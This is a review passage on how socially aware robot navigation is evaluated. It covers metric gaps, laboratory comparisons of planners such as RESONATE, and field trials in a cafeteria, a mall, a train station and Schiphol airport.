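Francis and colleagues recommend a standard set of calculated measures, nearly all of which describe the robot's trip. These measures miss delays to the people around it. For example, a robot might stop in a doorway for 20 seconds and then drive on to its goal, while three people wait 1.5 metres away until it has gone.

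| Measure | Effect of the stop |
|---|---|
| Success | None, if the robot still arrives within the time limit |
| Time to goal | 20 seconds longer |
| Path length | None |
| Changes of heading | None |
| Closest distance to a person | 1.5 metres, comfortably outside personal distance |
| Time within personal distance | None |
| Aggregated time of the robot and the three people | 80 seconds longer |

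The people who wait at the door even improve the robot's distance scores, because they stay back from it. Aggregated time is the only recommended measure that includes anyone's time besides the robot's. It is the total time a set of cooperating participants take to reach their goals, so it includes the delay only if the researchers count the people at the door as part of that set.

*Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) proposes adding the pedestrians' time to the robot's. This is an improvement, but the sum doesn't show who loses time. If a robot saves 10 seconds by delaying eight people by one second each, the total falls by 2 seconds and the robot looks more considerate.

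*PopNavShift* (2026), a simulation study, keeps the pedestrians separate. For each pedestrian *j*, it calculates

$$\Delta T_j = T_j^{\text{robot}} - T_j^{\text{no robot}}$$

which is the extra time the walk takes because the robot is there. A simulator can run the same episode twice, once without the robot. A laboratory can only approximate this by having people walk the same routes with and without it, which takes more of their time. Even then, the measure records the seconds a couple lose by rescuing their bags, but not the annoyance of having to do it.

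Test scenarios have the same gap. Francis and colleagues propose a standard description for each scenario. In their example, a robot and a person meet head-on, and the robot fails only if it hits the person or doesn't get out of the area in time. The robot still succeeds if the person has to stop and flatten themselves against the wall, although the description also lists comfort and politeness as measures of quality.

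Ratings could fill the gap, and Francis and colleagues consider them the best evidence of how considerate a robot is. But ratings depend on what is asked and who answers. Asking "How safe was the robot's motion?" won't reveal that somebody had to wait. Gao and Huang give the example of a robot that enters a full lift before letting the people inside get out, but moves smoothly and alarms nobody. They conclude that researchers have no settled way to measure this kind of rule-breaking.

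### RESONATE: eight planners in one room

Trepella and colleagues tested eight versions of the planners described earlier on a Jackal, a small wheeled research robot. The dynamic window approach and MPPI each ran in three versions: without a social cost, with a Gaussian cost around each person, and with a cost based on social forces. ORCA and the social force model steered the robot directly.

The room had a usable area of 4 by 5 metres, and the robot's top speed was 0.6 m/s. Thirty volunteers aged 20 to 40 took part, and most had some familiarity with robots. Each wore a frame of reflective markers around the neck so that ten cameras could track everyone's position to within millimetres. The planners received these positions directly, so errors in detecting people did not affect the comparison. In a station, however, the robot would have to detect people itself.

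There were eight scenarios:

- **Passing:** one person walks towards the robot in a corridor.
- **Overtaking:** one person walks ahead of the robot in the same direction.
- **Crossing 1, 2 and 3:** two people cross from the same side, two cross from opposite sides, or three cross in an X.
- **Narrow turn:** the robot turns into a passage just as somebody has to come out of it, and then drives to a goal near a second person.
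- **Mixed:** one person stands still while two others walk across or past the robot's route.
- **Curious person:** somebody follows the robot and deliberately blocks its path from about half a metre away.

Each planner ran five times in each scenario, for 320 runs in total. Except in the last scenario, people walked at 0.4 to 1 m/s, treated the robot as another person and changed course only to avoid a collision. Afterwards they rated the robot's safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight from 1 to 5, without knowing which planner had controlled it.

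Learned planners were left out because most of those trained with a social cost performed poorly outside simulation, and a popular one was too slow, taking two seconds per decision on the robot's computer. In that time, the gap between the robot and a person walking towards it at 1 m/s could shrink by 3.2 metres, most of the length of the room. The network might do better on a faster computer.

The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 runs. The other 42 ended as follows:

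| Failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Time-out after 60 seconds | 24 |
| Collision with the surroundings | 8 |
| Collision with a person | 7 |
| Fault in the navigation software | 3 |

The robot failed to arrive in time more than three times as often as it hit somebody. A robot that needs more than a minute to cross a room 5 metres long has usually been in somebody's way. Even successful runs could be slow. When the dynamic window planner with the social force cost managed to overtake a walker, it took 50 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds without a social cost.

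The dynamic window approach with a Gaussian cost around each person was the most reliable planner, succeeding in all 40 runs. The dynamic window approach succeeded in 39 runs without a social cost and in 32 with the social force cost. Trepella and colleagues prefer MPPI with the social force cost overall because it was fairly reliable and had short times and good ratings.

These rankings are less certain than they look. A planner that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a one-in-three chance of completing five runs without a failure, so a perfect score in one scenario is weak evidence that a planner is reliable. Trepella and colleagues also made many comparisons, so they used a correction that makes the threshold for statistical significance stricter as the number of tests grows. Without it, 40 tests comparing eight identical planners at the usual 5 percent threshold would show about two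 differences by chance.

After this correction, 12 of the 40 tests on driving measures still showed a difference. Seven of these were for how much the robot turned, and ORCA in particular changed heading constantly. The planners also differed in time to goal in two scenarios, in distance from people in two, and in path length in one. Of the 39 tests on people's ratings, only the one for naturalness in the narrow turn still showed a difference. The other differences in ratings, including the high scores of MPPI with the social force cost, are weak evidence at best.

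### Keeping distance and getting through

The narrow turn was the hardest scenario, with an average success rate of 67.5 percent. It also most resembles a station doorway, since the robot and a person need the same small piece of floor at the same moment. Here distance means the gap to the nearest person, averaged over all five runs. The times come from successful runs only, and the rating is the average of the four questions.

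| Planner | Successful runs | Distance | Time to goal | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window | 5 of 5 | 0.36 m | 19.9 s | 2.70 |
| Dynamic window, Gaussian | 5 of 5 | 0.50 m | 20.2 s | 3.05 |
| Dynamic window, social force cost | 1 of 5 | 0.83 m | 54.9 s | 2.38 |
| MPPI | 3 of 5 | 0.50 m | 15.3 s | 3.85 |
| MPPI, Gaussian | 3 of 5 | 0.47 m | 19.9 s | 3.33 |
| MPPI, social force cost | 5 of 5 | 0.52 m | 16.5 s | 3.80 |
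| ORCA | 1 of 5 | 0.60 m | 31.9 s | 2.44 |
| Social force model | 4 of 5 | 0.45 m | 14.1 s | 3.45 |

The two planners that kept the greatest distance each got through once in five attempts. The dynamic window planner with the social force cost froze halfway round the corner just as the pedestrian appeared, leaving the robot at the mouth of the passage the pedestrian was trying to leave.

People rated its safety at 3.62, well above the 2.60 they gave the same planner without a social cost. Every rater gave it the lowest possible score for naturalness, 1.00. MPPI and MPPI with the social force cost both scored 3.90 for naturalness while staying only about half a metre from people. This difference in naturalness was the only difference in ratings that remained significant after the correction.

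Part of the robot's average distance of 0.83 metres from people may, however, result from its failures. The average includes runs in which the robot stopped at the corner and never reached the second person, who was walking near the goal. Any benchmark that averages distance over all runs has this weakness.

In two easier scenarios, passing and the first crossing, those of the eight planners that kept more distance from people tended to get higher safety ratings. For passing in the corridor, MPPI with the social force cost kept the greatest average distance, 2.30 metres, and got the highest safety rating, 4.00. The plain dynamic window planner averaged 1.87 metres and scored 1.40. In the first crossing, the dynamic window planner with the social force cost stayed furthest away and got the highest safety rating, 4.10. But it stuttered, took 22.6 seconds compared with 12.0 for the plain version,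 and scored 1.30 for naturalness.

People appreciate distance when the robot has room to go round them. Where the floor is too narrow for that, the robot can keep its distance only by stopping, and it may then be in someone else's way. The same cost terms that made the robot look considerate in the corridor also held it at the corner. MPPI with the social force cost got through in all five runs and still kept slightly further from people than the other MPPI versions, which suggests that keeping distance and getting through don't always conflict. With only five runs per planner, this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

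### Do the numbers match what people think?

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) looked for a calculated measure that tracked people's ratings closely enough that researchers could skip the questionnaires. They animated 24 recorded runs as seen from above, three in each of the same eight scenarios. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France rated them for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight.

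Distance to the nearest person and time spent within intimate distance matched the ratings best, followed by time to goal and average speed. Path length and social work matched them poorly. The result for social work is disappointing because it is the only one of the eleven measures meant to count how much the robot makes others move. It may be a bad measure, since the forces it adds up are only predictions. Raters watching dots from above may also notice distance and speed but miss when the robot inconveniences someone.

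The team also grouped the runs twice, once by the ratings and once by the calculated measures, and compared the two groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Using all eleven measures gave a score of −0.04. The best selection, which used five measures, scored 0.54, but it was picked from 2,047 possible selections. With only 24 runs, some of those would fit well by luck, so the selection needs a test on new data before anyone relies on it.

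Other evidence suggests that distance explains only part of what people think of a robot's behavior. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), three measures of how much a robot intruded on people's space had correlations of −0.18 to −0.32 with human scores, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. People tended to give lower scores when the robot intruded more, but intrusion was a weak predictor of the score.

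People can also rate a robot more highly even when it doesn't help them reach their destination any sooner. *Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot for residential buildings with 42 participants. The robot made a better impression when it could detect people from further away, at least where visibility was good. Some participants thought they moved most efficiently around this version, but measurements of their walking showed no gain. Many said they barely noticed a difference between the robot's ways of moving.

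### How people walk around different planners

A few experiments measure people's movement as carefully as the robot's. In a study described by Gao and Huang, Mavrogiannis and colleagues had 105 participants, three at a time, walk between six stations while a robot did the same. A human operator steered the robot, or it ran either ORCA or Social Momentum, a planner that exaggerates the robot's swerve to show which side it will pass on. The researchers measured the participants' acceleration and the energy of their movement, calculated from the square of their speed. The way the robot was steered affected how sharply people sped up and slowed down. Counting successful runs would miss this effect, although smoother walking doesn't necessarily mean a shorter trip.

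In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) examined how a robot's movement conveys its intent. Participants walked back and forth along a hallway, putting coloured stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot drove the other way, so they met it head-on at every crossing. In the first experiment, with 45 people, the robot's movement made clear either where it was going or which side it would pass on.

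The passing side was more useful. People moved more smoothly, considered the robot more competent and found the task less demanding, particularly when the robot updated its choice of side as they approached. That makes sense in a hallway, where pedestrians can already see that the robot is heading for the other end but still need to know whether to step left or right.

The team represents the pedestrian's guess about the robot's intention *g* as

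$$P(g) = \frac{e^{-C(g)/\lambda}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-C(g')/\lambda}}$$

where *C*(*g*) is low if the robot's movement so far fits that intention well, and λ is the pedestrian's inattention. Suppose passing on the left has a cost of 1 and passing on the right a cost of 2. With λ at 1, the pedestrian is 73 percent sure that the robot will go left. With λ at 5, this drops to 55 percent, little better than a guess. According to the model, then, a clear swerve should help a distracted person much less.

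A second experiment tested this by distracting another 45 people. Clear movement still helped them walk smoothly, which is encouraging for robots in stations, where many people are looking at their phones. The participants' ratings didn't consistently reflect this benefit, so asking distracted people about a robot may miss it.

Day and Karamouzas (2023), in *A Study in Zucker*, measured how much a robot delays people, which neither of the previous experiments did. Six graduate students, three on each day, walked across a 6 by 6 metre area of a university lobby with and without a TurtleBot, a robot 42 centimetres tall that drove at up to 0.5 m/s. The robot used one of three planners. Linear drove it straight to its goal at constant speed without reacting to people, NH-TTC chose its movements based on the time left before a collision, and CADRL was a learned planner. The students didn't know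 that the planners differed.

Subtracting the average walking time without the robot gives the delay in seconds. That average is 10.5 seconds for each of the first three scenes and 9.5 seconds for the intersection.

| Scene | Linear | NH-TTC | CADRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Adjacent | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Opposite | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Intersection | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

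The robot delayed people by 0.3 to 2.1 seconds on a walk of about 9 metres. In the first three scenes, it also raised the share of time in which a walker was less than 1.5 seconds from a collision, from under 1 percent to 7–13 percent. But Day and Karamouzas found no significant difference between the planners on any measure in any scene, and in two scenes the robot that ignored everyone had the lowest average delay.

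With six participants, and walking times that often varied by more than a second, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from the robot avoiding people. The robot was also low, slow and easy to walk around, and people might react quite differently to a floor scrubber. Day and Karamouzas cite another experiment in which people behaved more cautiously around a robotic wheelchair than around a humanoid robot, so results for one machine may not apply to another.

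Still, the workspace experiment by Stratton and colleagues suggests something similar. People's acceleration was lowest around the robot that took no account of them, and some commented that it "seemed more predictable". When a robot holds its course, people have to do all the avoiding, but they can tell where it will go, whereas a robot that keeps adjusting to them can make them adjust again. Although people walked more smoothly around the robot that ignored them, they reported more discomfort with it than with the one using the Human Scene Transformer.

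Stratton and colleagues also found signs of a trade-off between the robot's progress and the people's. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse, where the robot was large, people took less direct paths when the robot drove faster, and they reported more discomfort when it drove faster and more directly. These correlations don't prove that the robot's speed caused the detours, since both could result from how the participants happened to be spread around the room. But the pattern fits the simple explanation that when a robot and a person are heading for the same space, one has to go around the other.

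### From the laboratory to a station

Laboratory tests let researchers change the planner while keeping the robot, the room and the task the same. In RESONATE, overtaking time differed between planners by more than chance would explain, and the planners are the obvious cause. Researchers observing a robot at work in an airport can't identify the cause as easily, because the crowd changes from hour to hour. In a laboratory, they can also show that one software setting is enough to make a robot stop at a corner where it would otherwise have driven on.

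How a study assigns people to runs still affects its results. RESONATE used a different combination of people for every run of a scenario, so its results mix differences between people with differences between planners. Stratton and colleagues had each pair meet all five versions of the robot in a balanced order, which largely removes that problem but creates a smaller one, because people learn between runs. Francis and colleagues cite work in which people had significantly fewer conflicts with a robot in a hallway after it had shown them how it signals its intentions, a demonstration that most bystanders don't get.

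People who work around a robot also learn to avoid it without noticing. Some researchers told Francis and colleagues about robots that had a good record of avoiding collisions around the development team but then hit visitors, probably because the team had learned to keep out of the way. If a laboratory recruits colleagues and students who know robots, its results may therefore partly reflect how well those people avoid the robot.

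Instructions affect the result even more directly. RESONATE's participants were told to treat the robot as another person, while Kobayashi and colleagues told theirs not to help it. Developers need to know how much room a hurried stranger would make for a robot, but they can't learn this from either experiment because the instructions determined how participants treated it.

The conditions were also far from crowded. Three people in RESONATE's full area make 0.15 per square metre, half the density at which Metrolinx still describes walking as free movement. A planner that did well there could still freeze in a station, and one that did badly in the narrow turn could cause no trouble in a wide concourse. The scenarios had no luggage, no children held by the hand and no queue for the robot to cut through. People walked slowly along assigned routes and were not hurrying to catch a train.

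The participants also knew they were in a study, which probably makes people more patient with a robot and more attentive to it. *Point of View*, a 2026 paper on how people perceive robots' movement, considers scripted tests with few participants a poor guide to real settings for similar reasons. Studies also tend to leave unruly behaviour out of their data. *Look Further* excluded a participant who took a provocative stance towards the robot. This is reasonable for comparing planners, but robots outside the laboratory have to deal with such people. Gao and Huang, for example, describe children in a public place who deliberately blocked a robot's way. RESONATE's curious person is an attempt to bring such behaviour into the laboratory.

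It has no scenario for the opposite case, in which the robot blocks a person who does not want to interact with it. Francis and colleagues recommend first finding recurring problems in public places and then rebuilding them as laboratory scenarios. A toilet door, a short queue and a few suitcases would not be hard to set up. Researchers could measure how long people take to get through with and without the robot, and count how often they have to move a bag.

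## Field trials of research robots in cafeterias, malls and airports

In a field trial, researchers test a robot among people who are going about their own business. These people haven't been briefed and haven't agreed to be patient with the robot, so a trial can show how much room strangers make for it. However, researchers can't repeat encounters as they can in a laboratory, and they usually bring an operator and extra sensors that a working robot would have to do without.

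### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

If the theory of freezing is right, a planner that predicts people will make room should get through crowds where a planner that doesn't gets stuck. Trautman and colleagues tested this in a student cafeteria at Caltech over about three months. The robot had to drive 6 metres through a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. At lunchtime there were between five and thirty customers. Signs at the doors warned them about the filming and the robot, but nobody told them how to walk.

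The team compared five ways of steering the robot. The cooperative planner predicted the paths of the robot and the people jointly. An extended version of it also used typical destinations, such as the food counters, which the team had learned from records of where customers lingered. The non-cooperative planner used the same destinations but predicted each person's path separately. With a simplified dynamic window planner, the robot drove straight ahead and could change only its speed. In the fifth method, six people took turns steering the robot by remote control.

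An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run. If the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, the operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe.

| Steering | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with destinations | 108 | 19% |
| Cooperative | 89 | 28% |
| Non-cooperative, with destinations | 126 | 63% |
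| Dynamic window, straight ahead only | 80 | None, by design |
| Human operator | 85 | None, by definition |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. It had trouble finding a safe path through the crowd, so it steered the robot slowly along the walls, but the robot didn't move precisely enough to do that safely. The cooperative planners steered the robot into the crowd, where people made room for it. The non-cooperative planner might have done better in a hall with no counters at the edges.

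However, the two planners didn't face the same crowds. Trautman and colleagues also give the number of unsafe runs at each level of crowd density, and grouping these into four levels shows the difference:

| Crowd density | Non-cooperative | Cooperative | Cooperative, with destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| Low | 17 of 41 | 3 of 23 | 8 of 58 |
| Medium | 48 of 58 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 29 |
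| Highest (above about 0.8) | 15 of 16 | 11 of 14 | 5 of 5 |

The best cooperative planner made 69 percent of its runs at the two lower density levels, while the non-cooperative planner made only 41 percent of its runs there. If the cooperative planner had met the same mix of densities as the non-cooperative one, and failed as often at each density as it did in the trial, about 32 percent of its runs would have been unsafe. The non-cooperative planner was therefore about twice as likely to be unsafe in a comparable crowd, rather than three times as likely. The difference was largest at medium density, where people are close together but still have space to step aside. In the densest crowds, every planner failed most of the time, including the cooperative ones.

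The real crowd densities in the trial may have been up to twice as high as the published ones, which would make the robot's performance more impressive. Trautman and colleagues give densities in people per square metre, but they also say that they normalised the scale so that 1 stands for a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. At a true density of one person per square metre, neighbours stand a metre apart, not shoulder to shoulder. In a summary of the research, Trautman describes one scene from the trial as 20 people in 10 square metres, or 2 per square metre, while the paper gives the same scene a density near 1.

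The dynamic window planner made no progress above 0.55 on this scale. It planned half a second ahead and chose the highest speed, up to 0.3 m/s, that it predicted would be safe. Otherwise the robot stood still until the crowd thinned out. It could not turn, because Trautman and colleagues wanted to see how far the simplest planner would get. The result shows that a robot whose only option is to wait may wait for a very long time in a busy cafeteria. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary dynamic window planners, which can steer around people.

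The team also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, the approach behind ORCA, but dropped it before the comparison. With noisy measurements of people's positions, the robot behaved erratically and sometimes didn't react to a single person walking straight at it.

The best cooperative planner crossed the room nearly as fast as the human operators at most crowd densities, which is why the two were said to perform comparably. The operators still did better at every density. They found the robot challenging to steer at densities above 0.4 and extremely difficult above 0.8, so any slow wheeled robot would have had difficulty in that crowd, whatever its software.

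### What the customers responded to

"Unsafe" in this trial means something close to a standoff, which depends on the customer as well as the robot. If the robot drives at somebody and they move out of the way, the run counts as safe. This favours a planner that relies on people to move. Trautman and colleagues measured how long the robot took to cross, but not how long it delayed customers or how often they had to step back. The trial is good evidence that people in a crowd will make room for a robot that heads towards a gap, but not of whether they minded or did more than their share of the avoiding.

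Customers also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it. It was originally a low machine with a laptop on top and a camera about 90 centimetres off the floor, and customers hardly saw it once the crowd density rose above 0.3. The team built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso, with a tablet for a face at about 1.2 metres and a sun hat, and customers responded well. A cooperation model assumes that people know the robot is there, which may not be true for a low floor scrubber in a crowd.

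The planners also differed in how they moved the robot, and the cooperative planner's movement helped it. When a collision was imminent, its robot stopped driving forward but kept turning on the spot while it searched for a way through. A robot that visibly turns towards a gap gives people a reason to open it. The dynamic window robot just stopped, and Trautman and colleagues noted the halting problem that resulted.

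One interested person can hold up a robot for as long as they like. On one run, a customer came over to inspect the robot while its software was starting up. The robot turned to find a clear path, but the customer moved round with it, always staying directly in front. The team called this the "robot dance".

The operator's presence probably affected the crowd, as Trautman and colleagues acknowledge. A robot looks supervised when someone walks behind it and watches it closely, and some customers may have stepped aside for the operator. People might be less patient with a robot on its own. Since an operator was present for every planner, this affects the comparison between planners less than the absolute numbers.

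The robot also had help from three pairs of cameras 3.5 metres above the floor. They tracked the customers, and the planner received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Trautman and colleagues argue that sensors on the robot would provide much the same information. That seems optimistic for dense crowds, where the nearest people hide those behind them from a waist-height sensor but not from an overhead camera.

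The team attempted around 800 runs, completed 488, and didn't explain what happened to the rest. If the camera system broke down, leaving those runs out doesn't bias the results. But if the robot got stuck, the published rates are too favourable, possibly more for some planners than others.

### Startled people in a shopping mall

A robot can also cause trouble when there is plenty of room. Shiomi and colleagues describe a pedestrian in a real-world trial who didn't notice a robot until it was right in front of him. The robot had already begun to turn and was on a collision-free path, but he didn't know that and jumped aside. Jumping aside can itself be dangerous, for instance if somebody is walking alongside.

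The team suspected that the robot turned too late for people to understand what it was doing. They compared the time-varying dynamic window, which looks 1.5 seconds ahead, with their own controller based on the social force model. The robot was 1.2 metres tall, with a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base.

Twenty-five people first walked towards the robot in a mall corridor, starting 18 metres away, once with each controller. With the social-force controller, the robot began to move aside when the person was about 8 metres away. It kept straight on for much longer with the dynamic window controller, so the pedestrian did most of the avoiding. The average closest distance was 0.87 metres with the social-force controller and 0.76 metres with the dynamic window.

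Participants rated the social-force robot as less obstructive and felt better able to walk at the speed they wanted, but their measured speed was practically the same with both robots, at 1.16 and 1.17 m/s. The social-force robot presumably improved the experience of the encounter because participants could see early on that they wouldn't have to react to it.

The social-force robot did most of the avoiding when it met pedestrians, although its model applies the same rules to both. Shiomi and colleagues attribute this to how they calibrated the model. They fitted it to people who knew the robot would not turn and so did all the avoiding themselves, and a robot that copies those people will tend to do the same. This was unintended but useful, because a pedestrian who is looking at a shop window does not have to avoid the robot.

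For the trial with ordinary visitors, the robot drove back and forth in a 10 by 20 metre stretch of a corridor lined with shops and restaurants. An operator started each trip, and the robot then drove by itself. With each controller, the robot ran for two hours and made 27 trips. Two people then watched the videos and classified every encounter in which a visitor came within 5 metres of the robot. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the visitor seemed to feel in danger, for example of being hit, and abruptly changed speed or direction.

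| Controller | Encounters | Unsafe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying dynamic window | 168 | 6 | 3.6% |
| Social force | 160 | 0 | 0% |

Neither robot hit anyone. The two people who judged the videos agreed closely. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3 percent of the time, but that calculation treats every visitor as independent, and many came as families or couples. If the robot startled two people walking together, that one event counted as two encounters. The two controllers also ran in separate two-hour sessions, so the visitors may have differed between them. A controller with no unsafe encounters in 160 could still have a true unsafe rate of almost 2 percent.

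Like the definition used in the cafeteria, this one misses quieter kinds of disruption, because an encounter counts as safe if people step aside calmly and nobody is startled. In one scene, the dynamic window robot headed for a group of visitors, who moved apart and let it through the middle. The robot still had plenty of time to turn, so this was not an error by the planner's criteria. But people walking towards a group seldom expect it to split up for them.

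In a comparable scene, the social-force robot and two people adjusted to each other. The robot began to turn a few seconds before it reached them, and they drifted the other way by a similar amount. In another scene, the robot went round a whole group, then changed course again for a second one. The simulated repulsive forces from several people close together add up, so the robot can avoid a group without recognising it as one if there is enough free space.

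The corridor had plenty of free floor, and the robot met only about six people per trip. Even if all six had been within 5 metres of it at once, the density around it would have been about 0.08 people per square metre, roughly a quarter of the density at which Metrolinx still describes walking as free. Turning aside 8 metres ahead works well in such a corridor. In the Caltech cafeteria, the robot's whole journey was shorter than 8 metres, and turning away from one person would have pointed it at another. The two trials support different advice because they took place in different crowds. A robot should turn aside early if it has free floor beside it, but otherwise it has to depend on people to make room.

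### When the robot itself draws the crowd

A robot in a mall attracts people, so some of the pedestrians in its way have come to look at it, but planners generally treat the crowd as already there. In *Will I bother here?*, Kidokoro, Kanda and colleagues (2013) studied how this attraction causes congestion. They sorted pedestrians who encountered a humanoid robot in a mall into four types: those who stopped to interact with it, those who stopped to watch, those who slowed down to look, and those who weren't interested.

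Onlookers can fill a corridor even if only a small proportion of passersby stop to look at a robot. If 60 people a minute walk past and one in twenty stops for a minute, an average of three people will be standing around the robot. At 180 people a minute there will be nine, so the group of onlookers is largest when everyone else most needs the space.

If the corridor is 4 metres wide and the robot, 60 centimetres across, stands in the middle, it leaves 1.7 metres on either side. Nine onlookers standing in a ring 1.2 metres from its centre widen the obstruction to 3 metres. That leaves half a metre on each side, too narrow for the 60-centimetre-wide pedestrian in the earlier examples. If the robot moves less than 2 metres to stand against a wall, some of the onlookers have to form a second row, but about 1.6 metres remain free along the other wall.

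When onlookers gather around a robot, it may be unable to leave without pushing through them by the time its sensors detect a crowd. Collision avoidance doesn't prevent this, because everyone is standing still and no collision is imminent. Keeping out of people's personal distance doesn't prevent it either, because the onlookers chose to come close.

Kidokoro and colleagues therefore had the robot anticipate the crowd. Their system combines models of how pedestrians move through the place, how they interact with the robot, and how comfortable it is to walk there. The robot simulates taking different routes, including how many people would gather and how much they would get in the way of others, and picks the best one. In *Simulation-Based Behavior Planning to Prevent Congestion of Pedestrians Around a Robot*, Kidokoro, Kanda and colleagues describe a later version in which the robot uses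 such simulations to choose each next step as it moves.

The robot in the first study did "friendly patrolling", roaming about and being approachable. In a field experiment, people near the robot found walking more comfortable when it used the simulations than when it tried to meet as many people as possible. The later version also reduced the effect of congestion on walking comfort in a real mall.

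A robot that seeks out as many people as possible is a weak baseline, though. The comparison shows that anticipating congestion can undo the harm such a robot causes, but cleaning and delivery robots don't try to attract people. A fairer comparison for them would be with a robot that just follows its route. Walking comfort is also different from delay, because people may dislike squeezing past a group of onlookers even if it delays them by only a second.

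The method depends on knowing how many people will stop, and that number can change. Regular commuters would probably lose interest in a robot after a few weeks, once the novelty wore off. A humanoid robot in a short trial may therefore attract more onlookers than a plain machine would in daily service. But an airport or tourist site has new visitors every day who haven't seen the robot before.

### Children who get in the way on purpose

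In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues reported that children in a shopping mall persistently obstructed a humanoid robot. Some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it.

People can stop a robot by standing in front of it, because its safety rules require it to stop. These rules protect children who run into the robot's path by accident, but they also let children trap it for fun. A planner that assumes cooperation will keep predicting that the child will move. A planner without that assumption will search for a way around, but an active child can block the new route faster than the robot can turn. The customer in the cafeteria blocked Trautman's robot in much the same way, out of curiosity.

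Brščić and colleagues tried to have their robot leave before children began to abuse it. They built a statistical model of when abuse was likely, based on how long the children had been interacting with the robot, how many people were nearby and whether any of them were adults. The system used height to distinguish children from adults, with the cutoff at 1.4 metres. By combining this model with a simulation of pedestrians, the robot could estimate where it was at risk and move somewhere safer, generally closer to adults. This reduced the abuse in a real mall.

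Driving towards adults to get away from children can inconvenience bystanders, and it can conflict with Kidokoro's method, which often requires the robot to keep away from places where a crowd would build up. In a narrow corridor, the spot where the robot is safest from children may be the one where it most obstructs their parents. A robot in a busy place would need to balance its safety from children, the obstruction it causes and the work it is there to do.

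Obstruction also makes field data harder to interpret. A robot may be standing in a passage because of its planner, an emergency stop, a ring of onlookers or a child who has just run off. These causes look the same in a log that records only the robot's speed and position. Shiomi and colleagues' system ignored people who approached on purpose, since they had seen the robot and were unlikely to be startled. That works for preventing collisions, but such people can still hold the robot where it blocks everyone else.

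### Guiding passengers through an airport

The mall robot of Shiomi and colleagues got people's positions from eight laser scanners in the building. A trial at a Japanese railway station relied on outside help even more. *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*, by Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, describes a humanoid robot that gave directions and located the people around it using 128 sensor units in the floor, which covered only 4 by 8 metres. When the robot couldn't handle a conversation, it called for a human operator, who was in control 25 percent of the time. The robot and operator together successfully guided 68 percent of the visitors.

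This was a sensible way to test a service before all the technology existed. The operator mostly helped with speech, which was the harder problem at the time. But a robot that leads people through a whole airport can't depend on sensors under every floor tile.

The guide robot SPENCER, named after the EU-funded project that built it, carried its own lasers and depth cameras. The Dutch airline KLM had suggested the project because passengers who got lost at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport were missing their connecting flights, at a cost to the airline. CNRS News' *Navigating the Crowd with SPENCER* (2016) reports that the airport handled more than 58 million travellers in 2015 and that some gates are over 800 metres apart, which is a ten-minute walk at an ordinary pace. Örebro University's *Robot to help passengers find their way at airport* reports that the researchers began testing there on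 30 November 2015. One of them, Achim Lilienthal, said that Schiphol had just been remodelled and was now much easier to find one's way around.

In March 2016, the robot guided real passengers, who scanned their boarding passes on its chest and followed it to the gate. KLM (2016) reported that the robot adjusted its speed to the group, avoided obstacles and told passengers how far they still had to go. It could also speed up a little to get late passengers to walk faster.

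Its planner chose the routes that would cause people nearby the least discomfort, rather than the shortest ones. The robot kept its distance where it could. When it had to approach somebody, it slowed down and tried to move into their field of view, because a robot that appears from behind can frighten people. This addresses the kind of surprise that made the man in the mall jump aside.

SPENCER also had a head, which it didn't need for seeing. It turned its head before turning a corner, like a car's indicator, and looked at people who were nearby or walking towards it. Rachid Alami, who coordinated the French part of the project, explained that the look was meant to show people that the robot had seen them and would avoid them or stop. Passers-by may not have understood it that way, since a look could equally well invite them to come over and try the robot.

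### Leading a group through the crowd

A guide robot has to account for its followers as well as the people in its way. The group takes up much more space than the robot alone. If four people follow it in single file, a metre apart, the group is more than 4 metres long. At 1 m/s, it takes over 4 seconds to pass any point, and anyone crossing its path has to wait, walk round the end or cut through the middle.

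The robot may also get through a gap that closes before its followers reach it. It loses them if it carries on, but if it waits, it becomes a stationary object in the middle of a concourse, and bystanders can't tell what it is waiting for. A slower, wider route round the crowd might serve everyone better, although a passenger with ten minutes until boarding may prefer the faster one.

In the University of Twente's *Robot Spencer accompanies first passengers at Schiphol airport*, researchers explained that the robot had to recognise groups and luggage trolleys, wait while a large group went past, and check that its own passengers were still close behind. Mohamed Chetouani, who worked on the group-recognition software, pointed to the difficulty of defining where a group starts and ends in a crowd. He considered this too complex for written rules, so the team used recordings of human movement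 to teach the robot how to approach a group.

*How a Guide Robot Should Behave at an Airport*, one of several smaller preparatory studies, based guidelines for the robot on observations of passengers at Schiphol. In *Robots Guiding Small Groups*, Joosse, Knuppe and colleagues had a robot lead groups of two or three people, and varied what a tablet on the robot displayed and which way the tablet faced. People preferred displayed eyes to face forward and route information to face them. They didn't seem to like having the eyes face them while they followed the robot. Forward-facing eyes also show bystanders ahead where the robot is going.

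*A guide robot at the airport* (2017) reports that the robot guided nine groups of passengers. Kai Arras, who managed the project, said in Örebro University's *Spencer* that it had acted "safely and without disruption". The trial showed that a robot could guide passengers through one of Europe's busiest airports without the help of sensors in the building.

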